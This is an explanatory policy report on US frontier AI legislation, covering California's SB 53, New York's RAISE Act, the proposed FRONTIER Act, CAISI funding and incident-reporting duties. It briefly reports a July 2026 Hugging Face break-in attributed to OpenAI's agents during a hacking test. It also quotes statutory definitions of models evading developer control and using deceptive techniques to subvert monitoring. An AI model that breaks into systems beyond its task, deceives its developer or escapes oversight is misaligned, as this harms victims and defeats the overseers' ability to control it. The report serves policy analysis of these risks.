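# Laws for frontier AI: public funding, disclosure and liability

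## What frontier AI laws cover and which tools they use

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, whereas laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, mostly regulate whoever uses the system. Frontier laws address rare but very large harms, such as an AI system giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack autonomously, or escaping its developer's control. California enacted such a law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have their own, but the United States Congress has not passed one.

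### Who and what the laws cover

The definitions here come from California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) because the main federal bill shares much of its wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an archive copy of the full statute. SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications.

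SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so the law can cover a firm before it has a finished product. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Only the large ones must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is a set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, adds a spending test. Its top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI expenditure, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

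Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in these texts than in ordinary speech. Under SB 53 it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
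- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The harm must come from a single incident, so ten thousand separate frauds that together cost $2 billion would fall outside the definition, as would mass unemployment. SB 53 also excludes harm from lawful federal government activity and from information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act's definition is similar but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons in the first item.

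Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which each law defines differently. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) count only if they result in death or bodily injury.

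### How a compute threshold works

Engineers usually estimate training computation as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six comes from counting arithmetic. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much, or four more.

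Training a model with one trillion parameters (10^12) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the 10^26 threshold. The same model would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so a developer that stopped at 16 trillion would be just under it, at 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

A developer that stopped there might still be covered by the law, because SB 53 counts the computation used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original run. If the developer then used 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the total would be 1.06 × 10^26 and the model would count as a frontier model.

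For some designs, the total parameter count is a misleading guide to training compute. A "mixture of experts" model sends each token through only part of its network, so the estimate uses only the parameters active for each token. A model with three trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens, well under the threshold.

Legislators like compute thresholds because developers can calculate their compute before training starts and because the thresholds exclude small firms. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. California's legislature acknowledged this in the opening findings of SB 53, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and call for further legislation. The statute therefore requires the state's Department of Technology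 to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies to it and whether outsiders can verify this.

### The main tools

Most proposals combine several of the following. The federal bills named here come largely from *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

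- Public funding pays for government scientists to test models and develop ways of measuring their dangers, work that in the US falls largely to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- Disclosure duties make developers publish their safety frameworks and risk assessments and report serious incidents, as SB 53 does.
- Audits bring in an outside body to judge whether a developer reduces risk enough, and a halt power lets the government suspend or restrict a model in an emergency; the FRONTIER Act contains both.
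- Liability makes a company answer in court for harm, and Trahan's CLAIM Act and a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would apply it to hacking by AI agents.
- Licensing makes government permission a condition of building or releasing a model, while a ban forbids it, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would do for the release of superintelligence.
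- Voluntary commitments are promises with no legal penalty behind them, such as the accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

### Statutes, executive orders and state laws

The same rule can have very different force depending on who makes it. A federal statute passes both chambers of Congress and becomes law with the president's signature or over a veto. It can impose new duties on private companies nationwide, set penalties and create agencies, and it lasts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

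An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can use only powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the president, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* recounts that Joe Biden issued an order on AI oversight in 2023 and that Donald Trump rescinded it soon after he returned to office. In the days before 4 June 2026, Trump signed his own order, which set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Mollenkamp in CQ Roll Call.

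A state law binds companies that do business in the state. The largest developers do business in California, so California's rules reach most of the industry. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the state the test bed for governing frontier models while the federal government has not acted.

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. This displacement of state law is called preemption, and Congress can write it broadly or narrowly. Floor preemption displaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in force, while a broader clause displaces both. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes two legislative proposals by the same authors that differ in this way. A June draft would have imposed a three-year preemption of state laws on how companies build models, while a later rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would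 reportedly displace only the less stringent ones.

States can also choose to defer to federal rules. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer that meets the designated standard then also meets California's incident-reporting requirements.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, was broken into between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that the break-in was probably the work of its own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) during a test of their hacking ability.

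People who want quite different laws have cited the episode. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) argued for the FRONTIER Act. It said the system's actions could count as a string of white-collar felonies if a human had done them, and objected to treating them as a mistake to learn from without new rules. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI systems to that bill. Others could cite the breach to support liability, since there was an identifiable victim, or a ban, since the developer did not control its own system. The agents were taking a test, not serving customers, so a law that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered what they did. SB 53's definition of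 catastrophic risk does cover development and internal use.

### Congress in December 2026

The current Congress is ending without a frontier AI statute. When Saxena wrote in mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared the House Science Committee but none had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act was waiting in a different committee. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report from early December, found no clear consensus on which core ideas could become part of a final law.

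The new Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers. Mary Peltola's win in Alaska settled the Senate at 56 to 44, counting independents who sit with the Democrats (KSL, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026). In the House, a recount in Minnesota brought the Democrats to 260 seats against 173 (CBS News, *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December (Associated Press, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount*, 2026).

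Those majorities can bring a bill to the floor, but they cannot make it law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end a filibuster, the tactic of delaying a bill by refusing to let debate close. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every seat is filled, every member votes and no Democrat defects, the sums are these:

| Step | Votes required | Democratic seats | Republican votes required |
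|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |

The House range depends on Louisiana: 30 Republicans if Democrats lose both runoffs, 28 if they win both.

Winning four Republican senators for a modest bill looks achievable. Hawley has already put his name to an AI liability bill, and Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Overriding a veto looks much harder. House Republicans who have backed AI safety efforts include Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, and Nathaniel Moran, co-chair of a new AI safety caucus, but there is no sign yet that about thirty would defy their own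 president.

Much therefore depends on Trump. He has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, and before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). His tone had softened by 1 December, when he said that he and the Democrats both wanted to make deals, though his example was healthcare, according to WPXI's *The Latest*.

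### The dispute over a select committee

Democrats also disagree about where in Congress the work should happen. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, so they split it into eleven bills. A select committee, which a chamber creates for a particular subject, would bring the work on AI together in one committee. Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan one in September.

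The idea then became part of the contest for Senate majority leader. Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI and suggesting a select committee with the power and resources to keep pace with the technology. He complained that little had followed from the AI working group that Senate Democrats set up three years earlier. Van Hollen answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He lost to Schumer by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December. Schumer has not said where he stands, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

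Opposition to a select panel comes mostly from current and incoming committee leaders. Cruz said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, wanted to see specifics first. In the House, incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to Semafor reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, had declined in October to rule one out.

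Hickenlooper and Van Hollen have both tried to meet this objection by describing a body that would complement the existing committees. Van Hollen's would leave those committees' legislative work alone, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. This answers Cruz but gives up much of what would make a new committee useful. If the panel could hold hearings and hire technical staff but not write bills, a broad AI bill would still have to pass through eight House committees.

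## The case for public funding

Public funding for model testing has support from both parties, partly because it puts no new duties on companies. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same committee that the centre could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But Congress has kept CAISI's funding at $10 million a year for three years running.

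### The argument for public testers

A developer knows how its model behaved in testing, which tests it skipped and which results it left out of its published report. A government with no testers of its own has to trust the developer's account. Government testers can repeat a developer's experiment, try attacks the developer did not think of, and run the same test on rival models so that the scores are comparable.

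Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and 25 other groups, companies and universities made the case for public funding to House appropriators in April 2026. ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) says an effective federal framework requires technical standards, test methods and objective evaluations. It argues that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, has the expertise and the reputation for impartiality to develop them. Much of the letter is about American competitiveness, which may explain why such a mixed group signed it.

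Even the Trump administration, which opposes most AI regulation, has taken up part of this argument. Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026, and its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work. The task force was considering how officials could verify safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

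Supporters also argue that markets underfund safety research, because whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a reliable test for whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would cost $20 million to develop, save each of six developers $5 million, and spare the public $70 million in expected harm. No single developer would pay $20 million to save $5 million. The six could profitably share the cost, since together they would save $30 million, but each would do better if the other five paid. No company would count the public's $70 million benefit. A government that counted all $100 million of benefits would fund the test.

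Developers pay for safety research and have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. The case for public funding is therefore weaker for safety research in general than for test methods that every rival could use and checks that might make a company's own product look dangerous.

### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. An authorization law creates the programme, sets out its duties and often states a target or ceiling for its funding. The agency cannot spend that money until Congress passes an appropriation law, which lets the agency draw money from the Treasury.

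Different committees handle authorization and appropriation, so a programme can easily get the first without the second. The House Science Committee can authorize a large sum without taking money from anything else, but the appropriators have to fit every programme under an overall limit. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

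CAISI, by contrast, receives money each year, but no statute establishes it. The Commerce Department created it under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and changed its mission. A later commerce secretary could close it or give its staff other work. The bills to codify CAISI would remove that risk by requiring the department to maintain such a centre, but they would not guarantee its budget.

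Congress had still not settled funding for fiscal 2027 in November, although the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026. Trump's budget request would cut NIST, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for a bill that would cut a group of science agencies, including NIST, by 31%, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its bill until 12 November. Congress rejected the White House's proposed cuts to NIST in the previous cycle, so the House figure may not survive. While the chambers negotiate, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies funded at roughly the previous year's level.

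### CAISI's budget and powers

The fiscal 2026 spending deal provided $55 million for NIST's AI research, including up to $10 million for CAISI, and directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. H.R. 9363, the codification bill that the House Science Committee approved, would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

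Obernolte wrote both House texts and considers the lower figure insufficient. At the June committee meeting he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that in November he still hoped the House would pass the summer AI bill before the new Congress convened. Even if the House passed the bill, appropriators would decide how much of the $100 million CAISI received.

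The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That ratio implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. Developers spend far more. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024.

| Budget or proposal | Amount per year | Multiple of CAISI's budget |
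|---|---|---|
| CAISI, appropriated for fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million | 1 |
| H.R. 9363, authorization | $20 million | 2 |
| UK AI Security Institute | about $80 million | 8 |
| Great American AI Act draft, authorization | $100 million | 10 |
| OpenAI's computing in 2024 (estimate) | about $7 billion | 700 |

Testing a model costs far less than training one, so a testing body does not have to match developers' spending, but it does have to compete with them for staff. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads (an assumed figure), $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing or secure facilities. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025. On the same assumption, $100 million would cover 200 people and leave half the budget for everything else.

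Federal pay rules make hiring harder. Kratsios told the committee that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested bringing them in for temporary "tours of duty". The ordinary federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000. The June draft would let the commerce secretary pay scientific and engineering staff up to the vice president's salary, which is a little under $300,000. It would also remove the limit of 15 on technical experts NIST can hire under an existing special authority. Obernolte also tried to lift that limit in H.R. 9363, but withdrew that amendment as well.

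The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is the main Senate bill to codify CAISI. Its sponsors are Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, and Republican Marsha Blackburn. The bill would establish CAISI within NIST to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The centre would organise "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and "blue-teaming", in which specialists review a system's security and help fix it. It would also check whether existing tests measure what they claim to measure. A separate section would expand the authority to hire critical technical experts.

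The June draft would give the director 27 duties. Some are central to catastrophic risk, such as evaluating models and examining safeguards against their use in chemical or biological weapons. Others have little to do with it, such as listing high-priority occupations for AI training. The $100 million would also have to pay for administering the draft's disclosure rules and licensing its auditors. A budget ten times as large would therefore pay for much less than ten times as much testing.

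CAISI's recent problems go beyond its budget. A director hired in April 2026 lost his job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

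In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings in deference to the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News carried. The June draft offers little protection against interference, since it would have the commerce secretary appoint the director and sets no fixed term or limit on dismissal.

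### Computing for outside researchers

Public money can also pay for research outside government. University researchers rarely have the computing power to study large models, so developers do most of this work themselves. To try to change that, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Researchers can apply to use computing, data and software provided by federal agencies and companies.

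The CREATE AI Act, first introduced in 2023, would make the resource permanent. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for an Obernolte bill that would write the resource into law, and the Great American AI Act draft contains a similar provision. Obernolte told the committee that without shared resources, advanced research might happen only behind closed doors at large companies. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists researchers, institutions, government bodies and small companies among the resource's users.

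A federal task force estimated in 2023 that the full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The House has passed a spending bill with $30 million for it, about 7% of that yearly figure, according to MacKenzie's *House passes approps bill boosting funding for NIST, NAIRR, BIS*. The full amount would let many more academics examine models whose weights are public and try to reproduce developers' published results, though it would not let them train frontier models. How much this would improve safety depends on who gets the computing time, because the resource is for all AI research, including work that makes models more capable.

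California has a similar plan for a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute. SB 53, a law mainly about disclosure, calls for a consortium to design the cluster, which would be housed within the University of California if possible, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The CalCompute section takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it.

### The $32 billion roadmap of 2024

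The largest call for public AI funding in Congress came in May 2024, when Senators Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, both Democrats, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, published a roadmap for AI policy. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development, a figure they took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and wanted emergency appropriations to reach that level quickly. The money would have covered research across the government, including the National AI Research Resource and NIST's work on AI testing.

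Congress provided nothing on that scale. The fiscal 2026 deal gave NIST's AI research $55 million, less than 0.2% of the roadmap's figure. Other agencies also pay for AI research from their general budgets, so the actual shortfall is smaller than that comparison suggests. But the same deal cut funding for the National Science Foundation, a main source of academic AI grants, by nearly 4%.

The government commits larger sums to applying AI. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed science, even as overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A pledge of that kind pays mainly for scientists to use AI, so supporters of public testing cannot count on general enthusiasm for AI spending to fund CAISI.

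### Who should pay: taxpayers or developers

Developers could pay for their own oversight. The June draft would let CAISI's director charge fees to large frontier developers and to licensed auditors. The fees could not exceed the centre's costs, and the director would have to set them through public rulemaking. The money would go into a separate Treasury account, and the centre could spend it without waiting for Congress to appropriate it.

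The best-known American model is drug review at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before 1992, Congress paid for it from general appropriations, and companies complained of long delays. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, a company pays a fee when it submits a new drug for approval, and the FDA keeps the fee even if it rejects the drug. In fiscal 2026 the fee was about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data. Companies also pay a yearly fee for their approved products. The FDA can spend the money only on reviewing drugs, and can collect it only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set minimum. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the programme's cost.

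The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's audit office. Much of the improvement came from hiring more reviewers, which CAISI's supporters also want to do.

The main objection to fees is capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Drug companies gain influence over the FDA through the renewal of the fee law, not through individual fees, which are the same whatever the agency decides. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, such as acting on 90% of standard applications within ten months. The agency would lose much of its staff budget if the law lapsed, so it has reason to agree to goals that companies like.

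Those goals may have affected safety. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the analysis in a letter to the journal. Even if the finding is right, it suggests that the deadlines caused the problems, and a legislature could charge fees without setting deadlines.

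CAISI would face somewhat different risks. The June draft would give it no power to approve models, so companies would have less reason to press it for speed. But it would depend on far fewer payers. If five developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, which is under 0.3% of OpenAI's estimated computing bill for 2024 but a fifth of the centre's income. Unlike the FDA law, the draft sets no minimum for congressional funding, so Congress could let fees replace appropriations. The section also expires after three years, which would give developers an early chance to bargain over its renewal.

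General appropriations create a different dependence, because any president or appropriations committee that disliked CAISI's findings could try to cut its budget. That budget has stayed flat while the agency's workload has grown. Combining appropriations with fees looks safer than relying on either alone. Congress would appropriate a minimum for research and testing, and developers would pay fees, set by formula, for work they make necessary, such as reviewing their audits.

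### Whether testers can get access

More money would not give CAISI a legal right to access companies' models or information. The Senate bill provides for assessments based on "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". The June draft keeps nearly the same wording, although it would also send CAISI reports from mandatory outside audits. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the US institute test major models before release. No statute compels companies to give the UK institute access either.

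Testers need access to more than the public product, which can hide what the underlying model can do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. A tester who asks the public version for help with a pathogen may learn only that it refuses. To find out what the model would do if someone removed the refusals, the tester needs a version without them, which only the developer can supply. Crash testing is easier in this respect because a government can buy a car and test it without the manufacturer's help.

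Supporters reply that developers have good reasons to cooperate. Customers trust a favourable result from a government laboratory more than one from the company itself, and government scientists may know things about weapons that companies do not. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Supporters can also point out that a legal right of access would be little use to a centre that lacked the staff to exercise it.

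This reply is weaker when a bad test result could delay a valuable product, which is when the public most needs the test. Obernolte told the July hearing that the Hugging Face breach underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission. But the breach began in a test that OpenAI was running, and a larger CAISI budget would not have entitled government scientists to observe the test.

The June draft offers confidentiality to encourage voluntary sharing. CAISI could not publish what a company shared under these provisions unless the company agreed, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the activity it concerned. Companies would have less to fear from showing CAISI a troubling result. But if CAISI discovered a serious danger through this information, it could not tell the public without the developer's consent.

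## The case for disclosure duties

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require developers to disclose some of the information that CAISI can only request. Both laws require safety frameworks, reports on new models and incident reports, and California's also protects employees who raise concerns.

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text follows SB 53 closely, often word for word.

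### Why supporters want disclosure

Disclosure duties, like public testing, would narrow the gap between what developers know and what outsiders know. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked whether a laboratory that found a new and dangerous capability in its model would tell the world, tell the government in confidence, or quietly fix the problem before release. They proposed a voluntary national reporting hub. Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that a company with a product to launch should not decide for itself whether to report such a discovery.

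Publication also lets a state enforce promises that used to be voluntary. Suppose a company promises in its published framework that outside specialists will test whether each model can help with biological weapons before release, then skips the test to meet a launch date. Under SB 53, the state's Attorney General can sue, because the company must comply with that framework. In the findings included in AGORA's copy of the statute, the legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A binding rule also protects a careful company from a rival that would save money by dropping its safeguards.

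The third argument is that it is too early for the law to prescribe particular safety tests. Researchers do not agree on which tests would show that a model is safe, so a statute could lock in poor ones. A disclosure duty lets developers choose their tests but requires them to make that choice public, so legislators can compare several companies' methods before requiring any of them. Brookings describes California's approach as building the evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology.

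Compliance should cost little, since Brookings estimates that only five to eight companies are large enough to be subject to all the duties, and most of them already did much of the required work. If compliance took ten full-time staff at $250,000 each (assumed figures), it would cost $2.5 million a year, or 0.5% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI and Google did not oppose it, though both stressed the need for federal preemption. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a conference in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure. A sceptic could take the industry's acceptance as a sign that the laws require little beyond what companies were already doing.

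### Publishing and following a safety framework

Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must have a safety framework and publish it on their websites. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also address the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

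The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. New York's law lists the same subjects, but its wording is a little stricter. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires one that shows "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. The stricter wording may give New York's regulator better grounds for rejecting a vague document.

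Developers in both states may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Neither statute requires anyone outside the company to check that a redaction was necessary.

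In California, a large developer that fails to publish a compliant framework or to follow its own faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to collect. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version its legislature passed in June 2025. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum for a single violation is 0.2% of that revenue, and less than the assumed yearly cost of compliance. Violations can add up, and a state lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but the fines alone would not stop a large company that badly wanted to launch.

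The more serious weakness is that each developer writes its own framework, so these laws punish companies more readily for breaking a commitment than for making a vague one. A company that commits to outside testing before every release breaks the law if it skips a test, but one that says it will "consider" outside testing can hardly break the law, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer that wording. Supporters can answer that customers, journalists and legislators will compare the published frameworks and notice the vague ones. The 30-day rule also stops a company from quietly deleting a commitment, though the company can still delete one openly if it explains why.

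### Publishing a report with each new model

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains little more than basic product information: the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

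A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. Readers can then compare the company's general promises with its report on a particular model. A developer can put all this in its system card, the technical document that companies usually issue with a new model. The redaction rule and the penalties are the same as for frameworks.

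Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company could therefore use a model internally for months, to write software or help train the next model, without publishing a report. Large developers must instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These confidential summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. A developer can choose a different reasonable schedule in California by notifying the state, but in New York the office must agree to it.

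Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The penalties in both states apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that had trained a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but neither state's attorney general could collect these penalties if it failed to do so.

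New York also requires large developers to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts and paying its share of the new office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, and failure to file costs $1,000 a day. Unlike a licensing authority, the office has no power under the statute to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous.

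The office can also write rules, and may consider adding reporting or publication duties, such as providing follow-up information after an incident. DWT notes that SB 53 gives California's agency no comparably broad power. New York could therefore strengthen its disclosure rules without passing another law.

### Reporting critical safety incidents

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, which all frontier developers must report:

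- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

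The RAISE Act has the same definition. Neither law defines "loss of control".

The injury requirement leaves out much of what a government would want to know early. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to a death or an injury, which might happen months later.

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In both states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But this deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.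 Read literally, it would not cover stolen weights that someone was about to use in an attack, because nobody would have been hurt yet.

The short reporting form covers the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can report incidents too. A large developer that fails to report faces the same penalties as one without a framework.

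Developers have little need to redact these reports, because both states exempt them from public-records laws. California officials must also "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before they pass a report to other parts of government. The public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Because there are so few developers, a summary that hid their identities might contain little information.

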